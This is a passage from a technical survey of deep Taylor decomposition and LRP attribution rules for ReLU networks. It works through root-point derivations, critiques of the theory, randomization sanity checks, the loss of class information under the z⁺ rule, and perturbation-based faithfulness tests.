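Sensitivity analysis is an extreme case of the same expansion. If the reference point x̃ is an infinitesimal step down the gradient from the input, the scores are proportional to the squared partial derivatives. Nearly all of the output then stays in the f(x̃) term, so the heatmap accounts for almost none of it.

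### One neuron at a time

A single ReLU unit is much easier to expand because its roots are easy to find and, as long as it stays on, it is exactly linear, so there is no error term. Montavon and colleagues therefore replace the one hard expansion with many easy ones. They treat the relevance of each unit as a function of the activations below it, find a root of that function, and pass the terms of the expansion down as relevance. *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, a workshop paper on the method, starts from the reasonable assumption that a first-order expansion is correct for simple models such as single neurons, then extends it to more layers.

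The derivation starts with a network that has one hidden layer of ReLU units and outputs the sum of their activations. No activation can be negative, so the sum is zero only when all of them are zero. A Taylor expansion of the output around that point gives each hidden unit a relevance equal to its activation.

The next step is to divide that relevance among the inputs. Start at the input x and move in a straight line, in some direction v, until the unit's total reaches zero. The stopping point is the root. Sixt and Landgraf write out the general result, in which input i receives the fraction

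w_i v_i / Σ_k w_k v_k

of the unit's relevance. The choice of rule is thus a choice of direction.

**The w² rule** uses the nearest root, which lies along the weight vector from the input. Setting v_i = w_i makes the shares proportional to the squared weights. For the unit max(0, x1 + x2) at the input (1, 2), the activation is 3 and the nearest root is (−0.5, 0.5). Each input differs from its value at the root by 1.5, so each scores 1.5, although x2 is twice as large as x1. The input values affect the scores only through the relevance arriving from the layer above.

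**The z⁺ rule** is for inputs that can't be negative, such as the activations of a ReLU layer. The root (−0.5, 0.5) is then impossible, because no ReLU outputs −0.5. The z⁺ rule shrinks all inputs with positive weights towards zero by the same factor and leaves the others unchanged. Here the root is the origin, and the scores are 1 and 2.

**The bounded-input rule** is for pixels, whose values lie between a lowest value l_i (zero or below) and a highest value h_i (zero or above). Each input moves towards the limit that would reduce the unit's total, which is l_i if its weight is positive and h_i if it is negative. The rule is

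R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − h_i w_ij⁻) / (Σ_k (x_k w_kj − l_k w_kj⁺ − h_k w_kj⁻)) × R_j

A black pixel with a negative weight gets a positive score under this rule, because making it brighter would lower the unit's total. The rule can therefore give positive scores to the pixels where a stroke is missing in a handwritten "1", even if black is coded as zero.

The table shows the rules applied to the two hidden units of the earlier network at the same input, (1, 2). For the bounded-input rule, the inputs can range from −1 to 3. The table includes LRP-0 for comparison.

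| Rule | Root for max(0, x1 + x2) | Scores | Root for max(0, 2·x1 − 0.5·x2) | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | (−0.5, 0.5) | 1.5, 1.5 | (0.53, 2.12) | 0.94, 0.06 |
| z⁺ | (0, 0) | 1, 2 | (0.5, 2) | 1, 0 |
| Bounded inputs | (−0.2, 0.2) | 1.2, 1.8 | (0.56, 2.22) | 0.89, 0.11 |
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 1, 2 | (0, 0) | 2, −1 |

In the second unit, x2 has a negative weight. The w² and bounded-input rules still give x2 a small positive score because they reach the root partly by raising x2. The z⁺ rule doesn't change x2, so it gives x2 a score of zero.

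The derivation also handles negative biases. For the unit max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) at (1, 1), LRP-0 gave each input the unit's whole relevance of 1. The z⁺ direction leads to a root at (0.5, 0.5), which gives each input a relevance of 0.5. But a unit with a positive bias, such as max(0, x1 + x2 + 1), never reaches zero if its inputs can't be negative. It therefore has no usable root, so the theory requires biases of zero or below.

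Montavon and colleagues prove that all three rules give consistent heatmaps for networks of this one-layer form, but consistency doesn't make any of them the right one. Every point on the line x1 + x2 = 0 is a root of the first unit, and the root (s, −s) gives scores of 1 − s and 2 + s, so varying s can produce any pair of numbers that sum to 3.

Knowing which inputs are possible narrows the choice of root, sometimes to just one. If neither input can be negative, the first unit's only root is the origin. But the second unit has many roots with no negative coordinates, and the z⁺ rule doesn't use the nearest one, (0.53, 2.12). Montavon and colleagues explain that finding the nearest root within a restricted set of inputs can be difficult in general, so they make the sensible choice, for convenience, to search along a line where they know a root exists.

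### Two models of relevance

In a deeper network, the relevance of a hidden unit depends on the layers above it as well as on the activations below. An edge detector, for example, matters only if the rest of the network uses that edge. To expand a unit's relevance in terms of the layer below, we first need to write it as a function of that layer's activations. Montavon and colleagues call such a function a *relevance model* and propose two.

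In the *min-max* model, a small one-layer network learns to predict the relevance of each unit that needs explaining from the activations below. Its biases are never positive and depend on the relevances higher up, so they can switch off a feature that the layers above don't use. The same propagation rules apply because the model has the same form as the one-layer network for which they were derived. However, relevance is conserved only as accurately as these networks predict it, and the method requires training all of them.

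The *training-free* model avoids that by making an approximation. Suppose that unit k pools a group of ReLU units j, for example by adding them or taking the largest, and that the z⁺ rule has already explained the layer above. The relevance of unit k is then exactly

R_k = (Σ_j a_j) · c_k · d_k

The factor c_k is the ratio of the pooled value to the plain sum of the group (1 if the pooling is a sum). The factor d_k carries the information from above:

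d_k = Σ_l w_kl⁺ R_l / (Σ_m a_m w_ml⁺)

where l runs over the units above and m over all the units that feed l. The approximation is to treat c_k and d_k as constants when the activations below change. What remains is a sum of ReLU units multiplied by a fixed number, which is the one-layer case again. If the layer uses the z⁺ rule, the same argument works for the layer below it, and so on down to the input, where the w² or bounded-input rule can take over.

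Montavon and colleagues give informal reasons for the approximation. The factor c_k doesn't change if all the activations in a group grow by the same proportion or swap places. The activations below affect d_k most directly through one term in a sum over many units, so their influence on it should be small.

In the two-input network, the scores depend on whether d is treated as constant. The z⁺ rule at the output gives all 5 units of relevance to h1, whose activation is 3, so d is 5/3. If d is constant, the relevance of h1 is 5/3 × (x1 + x2), and expanding that around the origin gives the inputs 1.67 and 3.33, the same as the earlier z⁺ scores. But d isn't constant, because the relevance of h1 always equals y, which near this input is 2.5·x2 and doesn't change with x1. Expanding the true function around a root such as (1, 0) gives x1 nothing and x2 all 5, the same result as gradient × input.

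The argument about d_k relies on there being many units, so a network this small is the worst case for it. Even so, the example shows that x1 gets a share in the z⁺ scores because of the approximation. With a more exact application of the theory, x1 would have had no share.

### Digits and photographs

Montavon and colleagues first tested the method on images that each showed two handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection side by side. The network had to detect whether a digit from 0 to 3 was present. In the examples shown, one digit is a target and the other a distraction, so a good heatmap should cover the target and leave the rest blank. The network suited the theory well. It had two layers of 400 ReLU units, with activations added in groups, and its biases stayed at or below zero throughout training.

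They compared four methods on 12 images. Sensitivity analysis gave strong responses for some images and weak ones for others, and put some relevance on the distracting digit and the empty border. A Taylor expansion of the whole network, taken at the nearest point where the output fell below a tenth of its value, put no relevance on the background but still put some on parts of the distracting digit. The two versions of deep Taylor decomposition, one for each relevance model, put less relevance on the distracting digit and spread relevance more evenly over the target.

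Montavon and colleagues also checked the definitions by comparing the sum of each heatmap with the network's output. Expanding the whole network lost relevance, the min-max version nearly conserved it, and the training-free version conserved it completely. The last result follows from the training-free version's rules, because their fractions sum to one. The comparison of heatmaps is better evidence because the correct answer is known, but it relies on looking at a dozen examples.

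"Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition" takes the similarity between the min-max and training-free heatmaps as a sign that the constants are a reasonable approximation. The similarity gives some support, but both versions used the z⁺ rule in the top layer and the bounded-input rule at the pixels, which would make their heatmaps look alike even if the approximation were fairly poor.

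The second experiment used two large networks trained on ImageNet photographs, CaffeNet and GoogleNet, without changing them. This required some departures from the theory. Positive biases, which the theory doesn't allow, were treated as extra units that absorb relevance, and relevance skipped the normalization layers. The only comparison was with sensitivity analysis, on a few pictures from Pixabay and Wikimedia Commons. Deep Taylor decomposition marked a shark's dorsal fin, a cat's head and a pair of frogs. Sensitivity analysis highlighted one frog more than the other and missed part of the shark's outline. The paper gives no scores for this experiment and refers readers to separate work for a quantitative comparison.

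The heatmaps for CaffeNet and GoogleNet looked much alike, though GoogleNet's were sharper. Montavon and colleagues saw this as evidence that the method works on different architectures. It could equally mean that the heatmaps depend more on the picture than on the network, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Where the root points have to lie

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Around any input there is a *linear region* in which the gradient is constant. A first-order expansion is exact if the root point lies in the same region as the input. If the root lies outside that region, the gradient there can be completely different, and the error can be arbitrarily large.

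Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer doesn't relax this requirement. The valid root points for a unit's relevance must lie within the linear region of the network from that layer up to the output. This undercuts one of the main reasons for expanding neurons separately, which was that the roots of the whole network were too close to the input to be informative. The linear regions of a deep network can be tiny, and separate expansions have to stay within the same small regions.

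The w² root for h1 in the two-input network, (−0.5, 0.5), is an example. The other hidden unit, h2, is off there, and the network's gradient on the side where h1 is still on is (2, 2), compared with (0, 2.5) at the actual input. The root works for h1 alone, but it belongs to a region where the network computes a different function from the one it computes around the input.

The training-free method doesn't check for this, so Sixt and Landgraf measured how often it happens. They built a network with 10 inputs and three layers of 10 ReLU units, gave it random weights and biases of zero or below, and drew 1,000 random inputs that produced an output above 0.1. They then compared the gradient at each root point with the gradient at the input. With LRP-γ at γ = 1, the two matched for only 38.70% of the root points, whereas the theory requires 100%. The other rules they tried, including w² and z⁺,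 were also below 100%. The true figures may be lower, because two separate regions can have the same gradient and the test would count them as one.

They also compared the network's output at the root points with its output at the original input. Under LRP-γ, the two were identical in 13.85% of cases. Such a root can't explain the output, because moving from the input to the root doesn't change the output.

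The experiment used one small, untrained network. Sixt and Landgraf point out that this one counterexample is enough to disprove a general guarantee, and they expect larger networks to do worse because they have more regions. But the experiment doesn't measure how much the scores would have changed with valid roots, so it doesn't show how bad the resulting heatmaps are.

### Fixed roots and moving roots

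Suppose someone did choose valid root points everywhere. Sixt and Landgraf consider two cases, depending on whether the roots move when the input changes slightly.

If the roots stay fixed, the slopes from all the layers multiply together by the chain rule, and the scores take the form

gradient × (x − x̃)

plus whatever relevance remains at the root point itself. With a root at zero and no relevance left there, this is simply gradient × input. Fixing one root for each linear region would be a natural choice, since one would have to search for it only once. The scores would then jump at the boundaries between regions, just as the gradient does. Yet the noisiness of the gradient was a reason for wanting something else.

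The relevance a unit sends down depends on the slope of its relevance function, and that slope changes if the root shifts along with the activations. The theory doesn't restrict how the root moves. Sixt and Landgraf argue that one could therefore choose the movement to produce any scores at all and still claim to have followed the theory.

This last argument is correct, but it concerns the general definition, in which any point in the right region can serve as a root. Montavon and colleagues also require the relevance to be zero at the root and look for it along a specified line, so their rules give one definite answer. Someone using the z⁺ rule therefore can't produce whatever heatmap they like. The argument still means that the theory can't be the reason for preferring the z⁺ rule, because it would have supported a great many others equally well. Sixt and Landgraf contrast this with Shapley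 values, which are the only scores that satisfy a particular set of four axioms. Deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable uniqueness result.

Requiring biases to be zero or below doesn't fix the theory either. The requirement was meant to ensure that the origin is a root. A ReLU unit with a bias of −1 does output zero at the origin, but its gradient there is also zero, so a first-order expansion around that point assigns no relevance to the inputs.

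A network built from softplus units, which are smooth versions of the ReLU, has no linear regions and so no boundaries to cross. However, its Taylor expansion has higher-order terms, and each layer adds another order of derivative. A network with 20 layers would need derivatives of order 20, and Sixt and Landgraf see no way to tell how these would behave. They do not propose a fix for the theory and suggest using other kinds of explanation instead.

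### A later theory built on interactions

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, keep the higher-order terms that deep Taylor decomposition leaves out. They expand the output around a baseline input and sort the terms into *independent effects*, which involve one input variable, and *interaction effects*, which involve several. They prove that each of the fourteen methods is a particular way of distributing these effects among the input variables.

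Their example is a classifier that recognises a study room with the formula 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each object is present (1) or absent (0). With all three present, the output is 5. The book contributes 3 on its own, and the remaining 2 is an interaction that disappears if any object is missing. Shapley values split the interaction equally, so the book scores 3.67 and the desk and lamp 0.67 each. Occlusion credits every object with the whole interaction, so the book scores 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each, which sums to 9 instead of 5.

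Deng and colleagues propose three conditions for a fair method. It should assign an input's independent effect entirely to that input, assign an interaction's effect only to the inputs that take part in it, and distribute all of the interaction's effect. Shapley values, integrated gradients and one version of DeepLIFT meet all three conditions. DeepLIFT is a propagation method that compares activations with those for a reference input.

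Deep Taylor decomposition does not justify the rules, judging by the formula that Deng and colleagues derive for it. Inputs that contribute negatively always score zero, and the other inputs receive part of the effects that arise only among the negative ones. For example, in the output unit of the two-input network, y = 2·h1 − h2, h1 and h2 have independent effects of 6 and −1 and do not interact. The z⁺ rule gives h1 a score of 5 and h2 a score of 0, so the reduction caused by h2 is subtracted from h1's score. LRP-0 correctly gives them 6 and −1. But over a whole network, its stabilised version, LRP-ε, keeps only one first-order term for each input, as gradient × input does, and leaves out the interactions.

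This account explains what the rules do more clearly than the one based on root points, and it gives a reason to criticise the z⁺ rule that doesn't depend on linear regions. But it doesn't single out one correct method. For an interaction such as x1²·x2, Shapley values give each input half, while integrated gradients give x1 two thirds because x1 appears twice, and both methods meet the three conditions. The user also has to choose the baseline, which raises much the same problem as choosing a root point. The expansion also needs a smooth function, so for ReLU networks Deng and colleagues use softplus as an approximation.

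### The rules as engineering choices

Researchers still build on deep Taylor decomposition. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) uses it as background for a method that separates the contributions of different sensors to one prediction. The paper names two core design choices: where to put the root point and how to redistribute the bias term, which in its notation contains everything outside the linear part of the expansion. On this view, the theory gives the rules a common form, and the designer makes these two choices.

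Much of the method remains useful even if the rules are just designs. The fractions in the z⁺ rule sum to one and can't be negative, so its heatmaps are consistent in any network without positive biases, whether or not the root points are valid. The smoothness of its scores and the speed of the backward pass don't depend on the theory either. For a single neuron, the derivation is still useful for seeing which comparison a rule makes. For example, the w² rule compares the input with the nearest point where the neuron switches off, and the bounded-input rule takes into account how dark or bright a pixel could have been.

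We can therefore no longer claim that a heatmap is trustworthy because a theorem supports it. In any case, practice had already moved away from the theory's recommendation. Montavon and colleagues' tutorial recommended the deep Taylor rules as the default, which meant using the z⁺ rule in every hidden layer. After looking at heatmaps and testing them, people later switched to composite rules, which replaced the z⁺ rule in the layers near the output.

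Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from problems like these that every method of scoring inputs makes assumptions, and that a propagation rule is one such assumption, as is the choice of a baseline. They propose a ten-item checklist so that anyone who publishes attribution scores also states the choices behind them. They add that when two methods disagree, it usually makes no sense to ask which is correct, because the methods are based on different axioms.

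That is fair about the exact division of relevance, since no experiment could show that x1 deserves 1.67 rather than 1.21. But experiments can reveal other failures. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found that the heatmaps of several propagation methods, including deep Taylor decomposition, didn't depend on the parameters of a network's later layers. Stating a method's assumptions doesn't make that acceptable in an explanation of the network's output.

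## Do the explanations depend on the whole network?

The upper layers of a classifier turn features such as fur and ears into scores for particular classes. If a heatmap would look the same whatever those layers computed, it can't explain why the network answered "cat" and not "dog". Researchers test for this by replacing trained layers with random ones and recomputing the heatmap.

### Replacing trained weights with random ones

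In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of a trained image network with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output and continuing until no trained weights were left. At each stage they compared the new heatmap with the original. The network's answers become meaningless early in this process, so a heatmap that explains the answers should change early too.

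In a companion test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a fresh network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The network trained on shuffled labels can only guess on new images. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a network trained on these produces the same heatmaps as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the heatmaps don't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

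Heatmaps of the plain gradient changed in both tests. Heatmaps from guided backprop, which sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, did not change at any stage of the weight randomization. Sixt and colleagues later traced part of that result to a bug in the code, but they also got an identical heatmap after randomizing the last layer. Guided backprop's heatmaps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines without any trained model, so a heatmap can look convincing without containing any information about the network.

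The result for gradient × input, which gives the same scores as LRP-0 on ReLU networks without biases, depends on how one compares the heatmaps. The outline of a bird stayed visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of layers, because the pixel value is a factor in every score. But randomizing the layers scrambled the signs of the scores, and when they ranked the pixels with the signs included, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers. They didn't test the other LRP rules.

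### One heatmap for a cat and a spaniel

Sixt and colleagues tested whether the explanations depend on the whole network. They covered several versions of LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backprop, guided backprop, DeepLIFT and a few related methods. They ran these on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on small images. All the results come from 200 validation images, mostly ImageNet photographs.

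The simplest experiment keeps the network unchanged and explains a different output. Sixt and colleagues compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class, using the *structural similarity index* (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and gives 1 if they are identical. The similarity was very close to 1 for one group of methods, including deep Taylor decomposition and LRP-αβ with α = 1 (the z⁺ rule), and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. In one example, they used the z⁺ rule to explain VGG-16's scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" on the same picture. With both heatmaps scaled from 0 to 1, their absolute differences added up to 0.000371.

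The methods fell into the same two groups when Sixt and colleagues randomized VGG-16 from the top down. The first group's heatmaps stayed nearly the same even after some of the convolutional layers were randomized. Sometimes the new heatmap was the old one with its signs reversed, which they counted as similar.

They also measured where the information disappears. They kept the weights and activations fixed, replaced the relevance at an upper layer with random numbers, and passed these down by the usual rule. Then they repeated this with different random numbers and computed the cosine similarity of the two results, separately at each image position in convolutional layers. The similarity is 1 when one list of scores is a positive multiple of the other, so a value near 1 means that the relevance assigned at the upper layer makes almost no difference to the relative scores below. Every method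 except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99 at some lower layer. For the z⁺ rule, the median was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

Others had already noticed the symptom. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) applied LRP to AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet and found heatmaps that were specific to the image but not to the class. Montavon and colleagues had warned in their tutorial that relevance can lose its connection to the predicted concept as it passes through many fully connected layers. Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem attracted little notice because images in the standard datasets mostly show one kind of object, and because it is easy to blame the network for a strange heatmap when nobody knows what the correct one looks like.

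### Why non-negative shares erase the class

One step of relevance propagation is a matrix multiplication. Each column of the matrix contains the fractions of one upper unit's relevance that go to the units below. Under the z⁺ rule, the fractions are nonnegative and each column sums to one.

Suppose two upper units split their relevance between two lower units in the proportions (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), and the next layers down use the same proportions. For class A, all the relevance starts on the first upper unit, and for class B, it all starts on the second.

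| Layers passed | Shares for class A | Shares for class B | Gap between first shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.027 |

Each layer takes weighted averages of the two columns, and these averages lie closer together than the original values. Here the gap shrinks to 30% of its size at each layer. After ten layers it would be about 0.000006, and both classes would give the lower units shares of 0.571 and 0.429.

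Sixt and colleagues prove more generally that if a sequence of non-negative matrices converges to a limit, the product of the matrices approaches one of *rank 1*, in which all columns are multiples of a single column. The pattern of relevance at the bottom is then the same whatever relevance goes in at the top, except for a scaling factor, and that factor disappears when people rescale the heatmap, as they usually do before looking at it. Geometrically, the columns of the first matrix define a cone, and each further multiplication produces columns inside the previous cone, so the cone narrows to a line.

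The theorem excludes limits in which a column is zero or two columns are orthogonal. Non-negative columns are orthogonal when the two upper units share no lower unit. Convolutional layers come close to this second exception, because units far apart in the image draw on different pixels. Their columns merge first within a neighbourhood, and across the whole image only as the neighbourhoods overlap. A theorem about infinite products also doesn't show how much the columns still differ after 13 or 50 layers, so the argument needs the cosine measurements too. In Sixt and colleagues' simulations, the products converged exponentially fast.

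The heatmap still changes from picture to picture because the fractions depend on the activations. It marks what the lower layers responded to strongly, usually contours and other simple structures.

Negative fractions can prevent the merging. In the two-input network from earlier, h1 splits its relevance (1/3, 2/3) under both LRP-0 and the z⁺ rule, while h2 splits its relevance (2, −1) under LRP-0 and (1, 0) under z⁺. If every layer of a deeper network used these same fractions, each layer would multiply the size of the gap between two classes by 2/3 under the z⁺ rule and by 5/3 under LRP-0. After ten layers, the gap would be about 0.017 times its original size under z⁺ and 165 times under LRP-0. So the negative fractions that preserve information about the class can also produce the huge, noisy scores that the z⁺ rule was supposed to avoid.

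### Why DeepLIFT passed

DeepLIFT passes down the difference between the network's output for the actual input and its output for a reference input, such as a blank or blurred image. It keeps separate totals for positive and negative relevance. When relevance passes down a connection with a negative weight, DeepLIFT adds negative relevance to the positive total below and positive relevance to the negative total.

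This exchange keeps DeepLIFT's columns from merging. Sixt and colleagues confirmed this by building a version without the exchange, in which positive relevance uses only positive weights and negative relevance only negative ones. Positive and negative relevance then pass through separate chains of matrices, and both chains converge. The altered version still used a reference input, so comparing with a reference isn't enough to prevent convergence.

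Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found DeepLIFT sensitive to randomized weights, along with every other method they tried that leaves the gradient unmodified. This rules out the possibility that these methods ignore the weights, but it doesn't show that the scores from DeepLIFT or the gradient are right.

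### The defence of LRP

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, most of whom had helped to develop LRP, objected to using randomization to rank methods. They ran a different test on the same methods. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions one after another with blurred copies and recorded how fast the predicted probability fell. Several LRP variants and guided backprop clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although the gradient methods did better under randomization.

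They give two reasons for the discrepancy. One is that the similarity measure rewards noise. For a patch in heatmaps A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both heatmaps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave rather like noise, so part of their success may have nothing to do with sensitivity to the weights.

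The other reason is that randomizing upper layers doesn't change everything a heatmap depends on. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above can use it, and a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank before and after. Strongly active units also tend to stay influential under random weights. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for how often a less active group of units has a larger effect on a unit above than an equally large, more active group. If the stronger group is at least ten times as active and the random weights give it a positive total effect, this happens at most about 3% of the time. Architectures with skip connections preserve even more. When the researchers randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits still correlated clearly with the original ones, so a heatmap that had changed completely would have misrepresented the network.

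Both points are sound, and they make small differences in randomization scores hard to interpret. But they don't explain the cat and spaniel example, which involved no randomization, or the cosine results, which don't involve SSIM and leave all the activations in place. LRP-0 used the same activations in the same networks, and its scores did not align. The success on the blurring test is compatible with class insensitivity, because a heatmap can do well on a photograph of one object just by finding the object.

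Binder and colleagues also accept the basic principle. They think the test can show whether randomization affects a heatmap at all, but can't rank two methods that both pass. They are right that blurring measures something about the network people will actually use, whereas a half-random network is of no practical interest. They concede that blurring produces partly implausible images.

### Composite rules as a remedy

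Composite rules, which don't use LRP-αβ in the fully connected layers near the output, reduce the problem. Using one of these rules, Kohlbrenner and colleagues got visibly different VGG-16 heatmaps for a cat and a dog in the same picture, even though the network was trained with only one label per photograph.

By the matrix argument, this helps because LRP-0 keeps the classes apart through the fully connected layers, so they begin to merge only when LRP-αβ takes over. Sixt and colleagues found that composite heatmaps for VGG-16 did change under randomization, but mainly in how bright each part was. Sixt and Landgraf describe a case in which the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions. The upper layers can then brighten or dim 64 regions of the heatmap, but the detail within each region stays fixed. Such a heatmap could show that the network's evidence for "cat" lies where the cat is,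 but not reliably which markings separate one breed from another.

The composite rule helps less on ResNet-50. This network has a single fully connected layer, preceded by an averaging step that sends the same signal back to every position. Its last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 by 7, so a few 3 by 3 filters can mix relevance across the whole picture. Sixt and colleagues found that the composite rule didn't prevent the global convergence in this network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues had measured the rule's advantage on CaffeNet and VGG-16, where it applies LRP-0 to several fully connected layers.

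Gu and colleagues tried a different fix, *contrastive LRP*, which computes one heatmap for the chosen class and another for all the other classes together, then subtracts the second from the first. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), ordinary LRP heatmaps for VGG-16 still show a bird after several blocks are randomized, and the contrastive version removes much of it. But subtraction can use only the difference that remains. In the example with two units, after three layers it would leave +0.027 for one unit and −0.027 for the other, and rescaling would make this look like a strong contrast. The direction of the difference is real, but after many layers the difference may be too small to rely on.

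### Right object, any answer

Arras, Osman and Samek (2022), in *CLEVR-XAI*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the z⁺ rule. They used a network that answers questions about scenes of simple shapes, where the objects that matter for each question are known. The z⁺ heatmaps picked out those objects particularly well. Arras and colleagues suggested that the effect Sixt and colleagues described might dominate only in networks with very many layers.

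Sixt and Landgraf trained the same type of network, which answered 93.47% of questions correctly, compared with 93.3% in the original study. They computed 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer and compared each with the heatmap for a wrong answer of the same type and the heatmap for a different question. The highlighted areas moved when the question changed, but the heatmap for a wrong answer looked the same as the one for the correct answer.

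Sixt and Landgraf found that the network's architecture explains this. The network combines all 64 positions in its image features into 4,096 pairs and attaches an encoding of the question to each pair. Pairs that match the question become more active, so they receive more relevance. The layers that choose the answer come afterwards, and changing the answer has almost no effect on the heatmap. Sixt and Landgraf expect that the heatmap would stay the same if someone retrained only the final layers to report spheres instead of cubes.

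So Arras and colleagues' measurement can be correct without supporting their explanation, because a heatmap can mark the object in question without containing anything about what the network concluded from it. The result for the six-layer network shows that this can happen without great depth. However, Sixt and Landgraf only swapped the output being explained, which directly tests the last layer but not the ones just below it.

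### Newer versions of the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the bias towards noise. Their *smooth* test averages each heatmap over 50 slightly altered copies of the input before comparing heatmaps. Gradient methods scored noticeably worse on it than on the original test, while scores for the z⁺ rule and guided backprop hardly changed, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts. But the largest gap between methods on VGG-16 fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34, so noise accounts for only part of the difference.

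Their *efficient* test drops the similarity measure. It sorts a heatmap's scores into bins and computes their entropy, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. If e is the entropy for the trained network and e′ the entropy after randomizing every layer, the result is

(e′ − e) / e

A faithful heatmap should become more disordered, so a higher score is better. The scores ranked guided backprop above the gradient methods, reversing the 2018 order. No method ranked first on every network and dataset. In some settings, LRP-ε, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) ranked slightly below a random heatmap, which should have come last.

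Hedström and colleagues conclude that every method they tried passes the basic test, because all the heatmaps changed to some degree. That doesn't answer the criticism of the z⁺ rule, since a method that ignored only the upper layers could pass either the efficient or the smooth test. The efficient test randomizes the whole network, and they ran the smooth test from the bottom up, so both disturb the lower layers that z⁺ heatmaps depend on.

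They also measured how reliable the tests are, on a scale where 1 means that a test is unaffected by trivial changes and always detects disruptive ones. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the efficient one between 0.55 and 0.74, which is an improvement in most settings but still far from 1. People still use the 2018 version. For example, *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024), published a few months later, uses top-down randomization of a ResNet-18 to check a new attribution method.

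### Which rules fail

The criticism is decisive for some rules and doesn't apply to others. The table is based on Sixt and colleagues' proof and measurements.

| Rule | Does the class survive to the input? |
|---|---|
| z⁺ in every layer (also LRP-αβ with α = 1, and excitation backprop) | No, by proof and measurement |
| Deep Taylor decomposition with its w² or bounded-input rule | No, by the same proof |
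| LRP-αβ with α = 2, β = 1 | No, by measurement only |
| LRP-αβ with α = 5, β = 4 | Partly on VGG-16, much less on ResNet-50 |
| Composite rule | Coarsely on VGG-16, not on ResNet-50 |
| LRP-0 | Yes, with noisy scores |
| DeepLIFT | Yes |

LRP-ε with a small ε can be grouped with LRP-0, since Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that the two gave identical results. Larger values of α and β keep more information about the class but make the heatmaps noisy.

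LRP-γ is harder to classify because Sixt and colleagues didn't test it. It approaches the z⁺ rule as γ grows and LRP-0 as γ shrinks, so its behaviour should depend on the value of γ. In the two-input example with γ = 1, h2 would split its relevance (4/3, −1/3), and the gap between two classes would stay the same, though this is unlikely to happen exactly in real layers. In one of their illustrations, Binder and colleagues let γ fall from 1 to 0.01 over the convolutional layers and used LRP-0 in the fully connected ones. That should preserve more information about the class than using z⁺ throughout, but nobody seems to have run the cosine test on it.

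How much this matters depends on the task. Sixt and colleagues think the z⁺ rule may be acceptable for brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, where it has been applied, because simple local features already predict the disease and the scans contain little evidence against it. The rule would be less suitable for a scan with signs of two diseases, because it could give a doctor much the same heatmap for both diagnoses.

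## How well do the scores match what the model uses?

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which relevance scores match what the model uses. A heatmap can depend on every layer of a network and still mark the wrong inputs. Researchers usually measure faithfulness by removing the inputs with the highest scores and seeing how far the output falls, or by building a task where they already know which inputs matter. LRP does well in many of these tests, but its developers ran several of the best-known ones. Methods that only query the model also sometimes do just as well.

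### Removing inputs in order of relevance

A *perturbation test*, also called pixel-flipping, has five steps.

1. Compute the heatmap and sort the inputs, or small regions of an image, from most to least relevant.
2. Replace the first one with something uninformative, such as grey or random colours.
3. Run the network on the altered input and record the output being explained.
4. Replace the next one as well, and continue down the list, plotting the output after each replacement.
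5. Measure the area between this curve and a horizontal line at its starting height.

A large area means that the output fell early, so the heatmap had put the influential inputs first. If f(x₀) is the original output, f(x_k) the output after k replacements, and L the number of replacements, the area over the perturbation curve for one image is

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ_k (f(x₀) − f(x_k))

where k runs from 0 to L. The result is then averaged over many images.

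In the two-input network from earlier, the output starts at 5. Setting x2 to zero first lowers the output to 0, and then setting x1 to zero leaves it there, so the AOPC is (0 + 5 + 5)/3, or 3.33. Starting with x1 gives outputs of 4 and then 0, for an AOPC of 2. Every method in the earlier table ranked x2 first, so all of them would get 3.33, however much their scores for x1 differed. The test depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether their sizes are right.

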